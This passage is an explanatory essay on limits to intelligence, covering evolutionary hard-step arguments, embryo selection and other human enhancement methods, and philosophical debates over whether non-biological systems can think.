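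Probably at most one hard step, and possibly none, occurred after the human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 million years ago. If there were five hard steps and the last was completed only recently, the other four should be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that one of them also fell in the last 6 million is about 4 × 6 million / 4.5 billion, or 0.5%. A single step can still be extremely hard, but engineers are less likely to face a long series of obstacles that evolution passed only by luck.

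Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge a gap in this reasoning. If nervous systems usually evolve quickly into a type that can never support human-level thought, and that type then crowds out better ones, the planets where such thought does evolve would show no unusual timing. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* discusses a similar kind of dead end for early genetic codes.

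### The cost of rerunning evolution

The second version of the argument requires enough computing power to repeat evolution's work. Shulman and Bostrom estimated this amount from the number of neurons alive at any time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ insect neurons. They multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. To simulate a billion years of 10²⁵ neurons in one year, a computer needs enough power to run 10³⁴ neurons in real time.

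Simulating one neuron takes from about one calculation a second in the most abstract models to about 10¹⁰ in the most detailed. The total is therefore between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second. (The published range starts at 10³¹, which appears to be an error.) The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶. Computers were then becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring them to about 10³¹, a thousand times too slow for even the least detailed simulation.

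Engineers simulating evolution could avoid much of its waste. Most natural selection acted on traits such as parasite resistance rather than intelligence, and mutations that were always fatal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With a reduction of 25, an ordinary laptop could run the least demanding simulation, but with a reduction of 5, every version would remain impossible for the foreseeable future. If evolving intelligence also took luck, the simulation would have to cover many planets instead of one.

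The estimate therefore gives little support to the second version of the argument. It does not count against the first, because engineers who design and train a system directly do not have to repeat the evolution of insects.

### What separates people from other apes

If a hard step occurred after the split from chimpanzees, it should have left some important difference between their minds and ours. The three main explanations of that difference have different implications for whether the human level is a threshold or just a point on a scale.

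The simplest explanation of human intelligence is that people have a larger primate brain, with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke compared many species and found no ability unique to humans "in a strict sense", because each has some forerunner in other animals. On this account, human intelligence is a point on a continuous scale, with no threshold at the human level. More neurons might then add more ability, although the next threefold increase could add much less than the last.

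A second possibility is that humans acquired a new mental mechanism. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky propose an operation called merge, which joins two items into a unit that can be joined to something else. Merging "red" with "book" gives "red book", and adding "read" gives "read red book". Repeating the operation produces sentences of any length, and perhaps equally complex thoughts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that if merge needed a particular combination of genetic changes, none of which was useful alone, evolving it could have been very unlikely. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argue instead that language evolved gradually through natural selection, as the eye did.

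If merge appeared suddenly, it would be a threshold for human thought, but a threshold sets a lower limit, not an upper one. A mind with merge can form a sentence containing fifty nested clauses, but people lose track after three or four because they run out of working memory. A mind with merge and more working memory could do more with it.

The third explanation is culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their abilities mainly to knowledge built up over many generations. He describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861 in an area where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the local people also ate, but they had not learned to prepare it safely, and their intelligence was not enough to make up for that.

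Small differences in the ability to learn from others could have very large effects. Suppose that each generation invents one new skill and passes on a fixed share of the skills it already has. The total settles where losses equal inventions:

| Share of skills each generation passes on | Skills the group eventually has |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

If each learner improves from 90% to 99%, the group ends up with ten times as many skills. Slightly better learners might therefore make a species far more capable. This fits a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space and quantity but much better at learning from others. However, the experimenters were human, which may have favoured the children.

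Culture cannot be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised in human homes still cannot do what people do. Their brains must lack something, whether size, a mechanism or a better capacity for imitation. But if Henrich is largely right, "human level" describes what people can do with a particular body of inherited knowledge. That level would not be fixed by the brain, and it has risen enormously in 10,000 years. A mind that could store and copy knowledge without loss might go further than people even if it reasoned no better.

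### A rare origin and a low ceiling

Even if human intelligence was extremely unlikely to evolve, it need not be close to the most that is possible, because how often something arises does not determine how far it can then develop. Complex cells seem to have arisen only once in about 4 billion years, yet their descendants include yeast, oak trees and blue whales. Image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times, but their sharpness still has a firm limit because light spreads out as it passes through a pupil.

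Intelligence might be so rare that we are alone in the observable universe, even if a brain or machine with more memory and faster signals could far exceed ours. It might also be common, with every intelligent species reaching about the same level and stopping there. The dates of fossils and the number of clever species are evidence of how easily intelligence arises. To find out whether there is a ceiling just above us, we have to look at how ability changes when a mind gets more neurons, speed or knowledge.

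## Enhancing human brains

Most proposals for making people more intelligent keep the brain's basic materials. They change which genes a child inherits, the brain's chemistry, its electrical currents, or the devices connected to it. People already use several of these methods, so there is some evidence of how much they increase intelligence.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and transfers one of the embryos to the womb. Before the transfer, it can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence. Researchers use the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how strongly each common genetic variant is associated with higher or lower results, and the score adds up these estimates. For example, an embryo with two copies of a variant worth 0.2 IQ points per copy and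 one copy of a variant worth −0.1 gets 0.3 points from the two variants.

Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so a couple's embryos differ genetically. Selecting among them eases one limit, the role of chance in deciding which of the parents' variants a child gets. It cannot add a variant that neither parent has or make axons carry signals faster.

The expected gain over an average embryo from the same couple is

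gain = e(n) × r × 15/√2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores. It is divided by √2 because the polygenic scores of one couple's embryos have only half the variance of those in the whole population. The correlation between the polygenic score and IQ is r, which is the square root of the share of variance in IQ that the score explains. The term e(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

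Suppose Priya and Daniel have ten embryos, and the score explains 5% of the variance in IQ. Then r is 0.224, and the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.224 × 10.6, or about 3.7 IQ points. The table gives the expected gain for other cases.

| Variance explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

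Better polygenic scores increase the gain from embryo selection more than extra embryos do. Raising the variance they explain from 5% to 50% triples the gain, while going from 10 embryos to 100 raises it by about 60%.

The bottom row shows the best-known early estimate. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that selecting from ten embryos would raise IQ by 11.5 points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that siblings' intelligence varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This implies a genetic score that explains half of all the variance in IQ, and no such score existed. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

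Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real score. They took the DNA of 919 young Greek men, paired the men at random on a computer and simulated the embryos that each pair would have had. The score explained 4.3% of the variance in the men's test results. The average gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, which is the usual number from one round of IVF. The large gap between 3 points and 11.5 comes almost entirely from the accuracy of the score. (Karavani and colleagues also say that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten. That figure rests on an approximation, and the exact answer is about 2.1.)

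The average gain is a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average intelligence choosing among ten embryos, using a more accurate polygenic score that explains 15% of the variance in intelligence. The chosen child's expected IQ is about 106, but 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would score below the population average. They also looked at 28 families with grown children, averaging nearly ten children each. The child with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families, although height scores were far more accurate than intelligence scores.

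Many IVF embryos never lead to a birth, which reduces the gain. If only one in three of Priya and Daniel's embryos could lead to one, they would in effect be choosing the best of about three. Since e(3) is only 0.85, their gain would fall from 3.7 points to about 2. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on 2016 and 2017 technology, put the realistic gain after such losses at under one point. Parents who also select against heart disease or diabetes lose more of the gain, since the embryo with the best score for one trait is rarely the best for another.

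### Why scores predict less well between siblings

Polygenic scores are worse at comparing embryos from the same parents, as a clinic does, than at comparing strangers. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the group behind the 2019 study, gives two reasons. Scores partly pick up ancestry, which can correlate with wealth or schooling. They also partly reflect the parents' genes, which influence the home the parents provide.

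Suppose a genetic variant makes parents read to their children more. Children who carry it usually have a parent who carries it too, so they hear more stories and may do better on tests, even if the variant does nothing in their own brains. The variant would then raise an intelligence score built from data on unrelated people. But two brothers with the same parents hear the same stories, so a brother with the variant would do no better than one without it. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore stresses that companies need to check their scores on siblings, since their business depends on comparing members of one family.

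Researchers at a company that sells such scores ran this check on 4,642 sibling pairs in UK Biobank. Their score's correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.41 across the whole sample and 0.36 when they compared siblings. With a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives a gain of about 5.8 points from ten embryos, roughly double the 2019 estimate.

They then raised the figure to allow for random error in the test, which has only 13 questions. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at just 0.61. This error makes the genetic score look less closely correlated with people's true ability than it is. The standard correction is to divide by the square root of 0.61, which raises the correlation from 0.36 to 0.46 and the gain to 7.4 points.

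The correction is reasonable, because parents care about a child's ability, not the result of one short test. But it assumes that the test measures general intelligence and adds only random noise. The company repeated the analysis on 736 pairs of American children aged 9 and 10 who had taken ten different tests. The corrected correlation was 0.41, which gives 6.7 points. The two results support each other, but the researchers have a commercial interest and keep secret how they calculate the score, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. In 2025, another group using different data reported a larger drop between siblings.

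Most of the people in these studies have European ancestry, and the scores predict ability less well for others. Among the American children, the link between score and ability was 66% as strong in African Americans and 59% as strong in East Asian Americans. If the same holds between siblings, a gain of 7.4 points would shrink to 4.9 and 4.4 points, respectively.

### What companies sell

Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* lists four companies that offer polygenic embryo selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Herasight and Nucleus sell predictions of intelligence, though not all four companies have done so. According to UC Davis, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that some parents were paying up to $50,000 for services that include IQ predictions.

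Nucleus made the boldest claim in September 2026, when it advertised a gap of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). This is the expected difference between the embryos with the highest and lowest scores, but few parents would otherwise have picked the lowest. The expected gain over an average embryo is about 7 points with ten embryos, half the advertised gap, and about 5 points with five.

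Those numbers follow from the formula if the score explains about 19% of the variance between siblings, as Nucleus says. That 19% already includes a correction for measurement error in the same short reasoning test. If Nucleus used a correction similar to the one above, the uncorrected gain would be about 5.6 points, and the headline figure would be about 2.5 times what the raw data support.

A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could tell which embryo would be the smartest. It found that the company had not shown this. Nucleus said it would appeal. Nucleus could be right about the average gain and still usually fail to pick the smartest embryo. In the height families, for example, the score explained about a quarter of the variance, and the tallest child had the highest score only about a quarter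 of the time.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that parents choosing among ten embryos could gain at most about 6 IQ points, and notes that one person's scores on an IQ test taken twice differ by about 8 points on average. A couple may therefore not notice the effect in their own child. A gain from selection would still raise the average over many children, because retest errors go in both directions and cancel out.

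No one has yet directly measured how much polygenic screening raises intelligence. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence on screening comes from modelling rather than studies of children. Children who were selected as embryos using polygenic scores are still too young to take an adult intelligence test.

Professional bodies oppose using polygenic scores to select embryos. The European Society of Human Genetics called the practice unproven and unethical, and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised against clinical use in 2024. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine described it as a "nascent and unproven technology that should not be used clinically at this time". Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, goes further and asks governments to consider a ban, partly because parents may come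 to see a child as a product that failed to meet its specification. These objections concern proof, safety and ethics, and do not establish whether the average gain would be several IQ points or much smaller.

### Repeated selection

A single round of selection can only choose from what two parents happen to carry. Shulman and Bostrom described a way to fit many rounds into a few years, called iterated embryo selection:

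1. Choose the embryos with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat.

If each round of embryo selection added 7 IQ points, five rounds would add 35. Researchers have made working eggs from mouse stem cells, but doing the same with human cells remains the main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. The process would also need many founding donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people who raised them.

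In principle, existing genetic variation leaves a lot of room to raise intelligence. Suppose that 10,000 common variants of equal effect together explain half the variance in intelligence, and that the version of each that raises intelligence has a frequency of 50%. A person with two copies of every such version would be 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of 1,600. The physicist Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, made a similar calculation in 2014 and got an IQ above 1,000.

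The same calculation for height gives people more than six metres taller than average, whose bones could not support them. The calculation assumes that each variant adds the same amount no matter how many others a person has, but the evidence for that comes from people within the normal range. A brain made of ordinary neurons would reach the limits on wiring and signal speed long before its owner reached an IQ of 1,600.

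Farm animals provide better evidence than the calculation. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised several strains of chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks, a commercial strain from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as a strain left unselected since 1957. Selection can therefore push a trait with many genetic causes far beyond its original range, though fast-growing chickens also tend to have leg and heart problems. Growth is a simpler trait than intelligence, and no comparable experiment on intelligence exists, but it seems possible that selection could raise intelligence well beyond the present human range, probably with side effects.

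*SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his view that genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. That depends on the genetic scores used for selection staying accurate over repeated rounds. They would tend to become less accurate, because selection uses up the variants included in the score and repeated mixing of DNA separates those variants from the neighbouring DNA that actually affects intelligence.

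### Editing genes

Editing could add variants that neither parent carries, which selection cannot do. It could also repair harmful mutations. However, a large gain in IQ would require many changes. If 1,000 equally common variants of equal effect explain 20% of the variance in IQ, changing one copy of one variant adds about 0.3 points, so a gain of 15 points needs 50 changes. If the same 20% is spread over 10,000 variants, each change adds about 0.1 points, and the same gain needs nearly 160.

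*Embryo editing*, a self-published analysis that used results from 2015, is more optimistic, estimating that 15 edits would add about 6 points and 30 edits about 14. But it relies on the variants with the largest apparent effects in one study. Variants usually rank that high partly by luck, so larger studies tend to find smaller effects.

Researchers would also have to know which variants to change. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant with no effect on intelligence can appear to raise it because it sits next to one that does. This hardly matters for embryo selection, since the embryo inherits the whole stretch, but editing only the variant with no effect would not raise intelligence.

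All 50 edits to an embryo then have to work. If each is made without error 95% of the time, all 50 succeed in only about 8% of embryos. At 99%, the figure is 61%. Failed edits can also do serious damage. In a 2020 study, Michael Zuccaro and colleagues used the cutting tool CRISPR-Cas9 to change one gene in human embryos. About half of the cuts stayed unrepaired, and many embryos lost part or all of a chromosome. Newer tools avoid much of this damage by changing single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. In 2025 doctors used one to treat a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare liver disease. They corrected one letter in some of his liver cells, whereas enhancing an embryo would mean changing 50 variants in every cell of the future person.

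Many genes have more than one effect. People with two copies of a certain deletion in the gene CCR5 strongly resist the most common forms of HIV, but they seem to become ill more often from West Nile virus. Carmi Lab warns that higher scores for intelligence go with higher genetic risks of anorexia and autism. The company that tested its score on siblings looked for such side effects in American children and found that higher scores went with slightly fewer autistic symptoms and less attention-deficit disorder. This is reassuring for selection, which stays within the range a family might produce anyway. It is weaker evidence about someone with 150 edits all in one direction, because nobody like that has ever lived.

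The only known births after heritable editing resulted from the work of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who altered the CCR5 gene in embryos. He announced the birth of twin girls in 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none explicitly allowed them. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. In 2025, three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

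Few people in the field expect rapid progress. In 2025, Peter Visscher and colleagues modelled the use of many edits against common diseases and thought such editing might become feasible within three decades. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, whose company benefits if selection remains the only option, told SynBioBeta in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away".

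### Drugs

Stimulants work in adults within an hour or two. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, raises the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that neurons use to signal. Modafinil keeps people awake and most clearly benefits those who are short of sleep. These drugs reduce fatigue and wandering attention, but they don't add neurons or make axons carry signals faster.

In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of 47 experiments on healthy adults. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.2 moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

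| Drug | Overall effect | Where the effect was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), self-control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating what one holds in memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | No reliable effect | None |

On an IQ scale, an effect of 0.21 would be about 3 points and an effect of 0.12 about 2. But the experiments did not use full IQ tests. In most, participants took a single dose and then did a short, simple task, such as remembering a list of words or pressing a button when a certain letter appeared.

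Real problems are usually harder than that. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy young adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on different days, and asked them to solve knapsack problems. In these problems, people choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose Leila's bag can hold 10 kg. A 6 kg item is worth £66, and two 5 kg items are worth £50 each. The heavy item is worth the most per kilogram, but if she takes it, she can't add either of the others. She should take the two lighter items, which are worth £100 together. With a dozen items, no simple rule always finds the best set, so people have to search.

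On the drugs, participants spent longer on each problem and moved more items in and out of the knapsack. But each move improved the result less, and their final knapsacks were worth less than on the placebo. They found the best possible set about half the time either way. People who did better than average on the placebo often did worse than average on methylphenidate, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the drugs made people try harder but search more randomly.

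The study gave single doses to only forty people, so it cannot show how the drugs affect someone who takes them for months and learns when they help. The result fits the trial in which modafinil helped only people with lower IQ scores, and it suggests that extra effort is a poor substitute for better judgement about where to look. If a drug mainly helps people who are tired, distracted or performing below their best, a stronger dose will not raise anyone's best performance.

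### Electrical stimulation

In transcranial direct current stimulation, a battery sends one or two thousandths of an amp between electrodes on the scalp. The current slightly changes the voltage across neurons' membranes, making the neurons a little more or less likely to fire. The aim is to reduce whatever keeps a useful circuit underactive. But Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues found in 2018, in rats and human cadavers, that skin and skull divert about three quarters of the current before it reaches the brain.

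In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of transcranial direct current stimulation in healthy people. None of their 59 analyses, which covered outcomes such as memory and language, showed a significant effect. Other researchers objected that they had left out some studies and combined others that used different electrode positions, so the average could have hidden a benefit from one method. Still, an effect large enough to matter outside the laboratory should have been easier to find.

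Some later results look better. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people aged 65 to 88 alternating current tuned to the rhythms of particular brain areas, for 20 minutes a day on four days. The participants remembered more words from a list, and the improvement lasted at least a month. Those who started with poorer general mental performance tended to gain the most. This suggests that the current restored something that had declined with age, and leaves open whether young adults with good memories would benefit.

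Stimulation can also help one skill at the expense of another. In 2013, Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh taught people a set of made-up number symbols. Current over the back of the brain helped them learn the symbols faster but use them less automatically, while current over the front had the opposite effects. The study was small, but its result is what one would expect if a healthy brain already balances its circuits against one another, so that boosting one weakens others.

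### Implants

An implant could ease a different limit, the rate at which information moves into and out of the brain. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the areas that control movement, and a computer learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements. The published trials have involved people who could no longer speak or use their hands.

| Trial | What the patient tried to do | Words a minute | Words wrong |
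|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2021 | Write by hand | About 18 | Few, after automatic correction |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Speak | 62 | 24% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Speak | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Speak | About 32 | 2.5% |

The implants in the table are slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute, and the fastest of them get about one word in four wrong. At one bit per letter, 78 words a minute is about 6.5 bits a second before allowing for errors. That is below the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for deliberate human action. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient could move a cursor at about 8 bits a second.

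The technology greatly benefits these patients. The man in the 2024 trial could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease, and the implant let him talk to his family again. But his brain could still plan sentences and send commands to the muscles of his mouth. The implant read those commands and bypassed the damaged pathway to the muscles, but it did not help him decide what to say.

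An implant that reads the brain's commands for speech would add little for a healthy person, who can already speak. To beat speech, it would have to read thoughts before they become words, and nobody knows how to do that. Training is also a problem for any ability that no brain has, because engineers would have no correct outputs to train the computer on. When a device restores speech, they can ask the patient to attempt a given sentence and train the computer on the result.

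Sending information into the brain has the same problem. A cochlear implant uses about 22 electrodes to replace thousands of sensory cells in the ear. Many users can follow a conversation in a quiet room, but most struggle with music and background noise, and none hear better than people with normal hearing. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom doubts that implants will lead to superintelligence because surgery is risky, the eyes and other natural channels are hard to compete with, and the brain is probably the bottleneck. He also thinks downloading knowledge from one brain to another is infeasible because each brain represents concepts differently.

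Memory implants come closer to improving thought itself. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, an area essential for forming new memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They worked out the patterns that went with successful recall and played them back as electrical pulses. The patients' memory improved by about 35%. But epilepsy often damages memory, so this too may be restoration of lost ability. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues had found in 2016 that simpler stimulation of the same region made memory worse, so timing and placement seem to matter a great deal.

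A future implant might give its user instant access to a computer's memory and arithmetic. Most people already carry a computer and can look up a fact in a few seconds. The implant would save those seconds, but any large increase in ability would come from the computer.

### The same tissue, a long wait and small effects

All of these methods work through the neurons people already have. Selection and editing could give a child a better human brain, perhaps with more neurons or better connections, but its axons would still carry signals at no more than a hundred metres a second. Drugs and electrical currents change how active existing circuits are. Implants add faster parts, but the person still has to understand and use their output at the speed of the rest of the brain.

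Genetic methods also take a generation. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 will be old enough to do research in about 2050. Iterated selection would shorten the gap between rounds of selection to months, but the last embryo would still need to grow into an adult. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a note on Shulman and Bostrom's work, suggested that iterated selection might be one of the few ways to make people intelligent enough to improve the odds of building safe AI. MIRI could not tell whether it would help, since smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

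Drugs and brain stimulation work immediately, but their effects are small and do not simply add up. If a stimulant mostly helps people who are performing below their own best, someone who already has a good genetic score or has slept well may gain nothing from it.

Defenders of enhancement reply that small average gains can matter a great deal across a population. Because IQ scores follow a bell curve, a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people at the top. About 1,350 people in a million score above 145. If everyone's score rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, about 3,830 would score that high, nearly three times as many. Hsu has made a similar point when selling embryo selection, and Live Science quotes him as saying that people will want a child with three times the chance of getting into MIT. If a small group of exceptional people does most of the important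 work in science, tripling its size could speed up discovery, even though few families would notice a difference in their own children.

The reply is correct about the arithmetic if nearly everyone takes part. If only 1% of children came from selected embryos, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 2%. The reply also concerns how many very intelligent people there are, not how intelligent a person can be. A shift of 5 points would make the cleverest person alive about 5 points cleverer. Of the methods in this section, only iterated selection and large-scale editing could plausibly produce individuals far outside the present human range, and nobody has yet managed either in people.

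## Whether thinking needs a living brain

The substrate premise is that something other than living brain tissue can think intelligently. A mind could escape the limits of neurons only if this premise is true.

The premise requires only that some non-living system could do mental tasks as well as people do. The system would not have to copy the brain or be conscious. A chess program that beats a grandmaster has played better chess, whatever method it used and whether or not it felt anything.

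### Functionalism and the Church-Turing thesis

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as mental because of what it does, not what it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, usually comes from seeing or hearing rain, and it leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. If a machine had a state with all the same causes and effects, a functionalist would say that the machine believed it was raining.

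Some philosophers doubt that a mind could be made from many different materials. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) describes an argument by Rosa Cao that complex functions such as consciousness strictly constrain the physical structure underneath, down to fine details. Neurons respond to hormones, temperature and oxygen as well as to each other, so a part that did everything a neuron does might have to be very similar to a neuron. But the substrate premise does not require such a part, because two systems can get the same result without matching piece by piece, as when a pocket calculator and a person both get a sum right.

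The theory of computation provides a second line of support. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed what is now called the Church-Turing thesis. In Turing's terms, such a machine can compute anything a person could work out by following step-by-step rules, given unlimited time and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "step-by-step rules" is an informal idea. But mathematicians have tried to make the idea precise in several very different ways, and all of them cover exactly the same calculations.

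The Church-Turing thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules, and a brain may do other things as well. According to the physical version of the thesis, a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any physical system to any desired accuracy. If this is true and the brain is a physical system, some program would respond as a brain does. Experiments could refute this claim about the laws of nature, though nobody has yet found a process that clearly breaks it. Even if such a program exists, it might be too slow to perform as well as a person, for example if it took a million years to answer each question.

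### The emulation argument

Chalmers turns the idea that the brain is a physical system into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, meaning that they will simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

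The first premise rests on biology, since every organ, including the brain, seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws. Someone could deny this by holding that a non-physical mind acts on neurons. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical controls behaviour in a way a machine could not reproduce. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

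Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. In *Introduction*, an overview of replies to Chalmers, Awret (2012) reports that the theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like. But an emulation probably does not need unlimited precision. Ion channels in living axons constantly open at random and people go on thinking, so thought cannot depend on the exact position of every ion.

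Chalmers expects brain emulation to be slow to arrive. In his 2012 reply to critics, he allowed a century for simulating cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure inside neurons, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates. He also accepts that emulation alone would not exceed human intelligence, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it cleverer than the original. An emulation might still run faster than the original, and researchers could test changes on it that they could never test on a person.

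The philosopher Jesse Prinz attacked Chalmers's conclusion about superintelligence more than these premises. Prinz argued that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are probably simulated beings whose creators will destroy us before we can threaten them. Chalmers answered that superintelligent beings would probably run most of their simulations unobserved, like scientists who leave a program running overnight, and so would have little to fear from them. Prinz also thought that disease, weapons or environmental damage might end human life first. His objection concerns whether we will live long enough to build such a mind, not consciousness, understanding or performance. The part about simulation works only if computers can run minds like ours, which is more than the substrate premise claims.

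### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules proved G, they could also prove that G is provable, which would contradict G. So if the rules are consistent, they cannot prove G, and G is true.

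The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets people above machines. He reasoned that because a computer proves things by fixed rules, there is a statement, G, that it cannot prove but that a human mathematician can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can reproduce. This objection is about performance, since if it were right, no ordinary computer could equal a human mathematician.

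The usual reply is that the mathematician knows less than Lucas supposes. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. This may be easy for a short list of axioms, but nobody could check it for a program as complicated as a human mind, and people's beliefs often contradict each other. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley pointed out that people have a similar limit. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", and although everyone else can see that it is true, this does not make them cleverer than Lucas.

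Most logicians and philosophers reject Penrose's argument. Even if it succeeded, it would rule out only ordinary computers. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, and Chalmers replies that engineers could therefore build the same quantum processes into an artificial one.

### The Chinese room and living things

In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the book prescribes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise run the right program without understanding anything.

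Many critics answer that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the book and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand. Philosophers still disagree, but the substrate premise does not depend on who is right. The story assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so the objection is about whether the room understands, not how well it performs.

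Ned Block made a related objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next line. It would behave intelligently, but Block denied that it would be intelligent. No one could build it, though. If a questioner makes 30 remarks and has 1,000 to choose from each time, the machine needs entries for 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that talks well has to work out its replies in a way that needs far less storage.

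Searle held that brains produce minds through their particular biology, much as stomachs digest food, a view he called biological naturalism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a recent version in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), on which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course, but less so if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. One of his reasons, mentioned in Alex O'Connor's interview with him, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, is that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

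Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate questions, so his view does not affect the substrate premise. Defenders of biological naturalism often say that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Whether consciousness is more like the storm or the addition, solving a problem is like adding, because a solution can be correct regardless of what produced it.

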